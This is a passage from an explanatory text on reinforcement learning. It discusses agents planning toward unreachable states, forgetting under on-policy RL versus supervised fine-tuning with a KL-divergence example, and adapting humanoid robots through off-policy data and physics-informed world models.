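A separate detector may work better than looking for warnings in the agent's value estimates. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by imagining future states and then trying to reach them. Most of these agents pursued imagined states even when they were impossible to reach. Zhao trained an extra component to detect and reject unreachable states, which significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. A state that passes this check can still be harmful.

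### Forgetting old skills

Further training can make a model worse at handling situations it had already learned. If the new data covers only a new task, nothing in it preserves the model's older skills.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared on-policy reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. When the two methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better, both in language models and in models that control robots. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the new and original models, measured on the new task.

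An example shows why on-policy learning might stay closer to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, both correct, and gives a wrong answer the other 50%. The closest model that is always right keeps A and B in the same proportion, giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. Its KL divergence from the original is ln 2, or about 0.69. An on-policy learner tends to end up somewhere near this model because it learns from its own samples, in which A is four times as common as B. But if all the example answers in a fine-tuning dataset are B, a model trained to imitate them moves to 100% B. That model is also always right on this question, but its divergence from the original is ln 10, or about 2.3.

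According to this explanation, a model forgets less when it stays close to its starting point, and on-policy data is one way to keep it close. If this is correct, supervised fine-tuning on answers to which the model already assigns high probability should also cause little forgetting, and on-policy training that moves the model a long way should cause more. A divergence measured on the new task doesn't directly measure changes elsewhere. As in the DPO example with three answers, a model can look unchanged on the data at hand and behave very differently outside it. Experiments have found that the divergence predicts forgetting, but this could fail for a new task that has little in common with the old ones.

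On-policy training also doesn't protect every skill. Jiang and colleagues note that a network can lose what it learned about parts of an environment that the agent no longer visits often, which can happen once the agent has a good policy. For this reason, they keep some copies of the agent exploring. A strictly on-policy learner has no stored data from those parts to retrain on. A model that stays close to its starting point and forgets little may also keep behaviour that an engineer wanted to remove.

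### Adapting a robot after deployment

When the environment has changed, the robot eventually needs data from the new one. Off-policy methods can learn from fewer real trials because they reuse old data.

However, old data is useful only if the environment still responds as it did when the data was recorded. Suppose a robot has a buffer of ten million transitions from dry floors, the size that FlashSAC uses, and adds 10,000 from a wet floor. A random batch of 2,048 then contains about two transitions from the wet floor, so the critic still learns mostly about dry ones. Importance weights don't correct this, because they account only for a change of policy. The engineer has to discard old data, sample the new data more often or add the floor type to the network's input.

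*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines off-policy learning with a world model for humanoid robots. The researchers first train walking policies with SAC in large-scale simulation, using big batches and many updates per step. These policies worked on real robots without further training.

When Huang and colleagues adapt a robot to a new environment, it collects data with its policy's randomness switched off. All random exploration takes place inside a world model with some of the laws of physics built in, so the policy can try risky movements there without breaking anything. The researchers report that the policy adapts efficiently to new environments and to tasks outside its original training.

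Turning the randomness off leaves a gap in the real data, because the robot records only the action it already prefers in each state. The passive Atari agents showed how little can be learned about other actions from such data, so the world model has to predict their results. Its built-in physics makes it more reasonable to trust than an ordinary network, since the laws of motion still hold for movements that nobody has tried. But if the model is wrong about the grip of a wet floor, it could make a dangerous step look safe, and the critic would learn a high value for that step. The error would become apparent only when the robot took the step in the real world.
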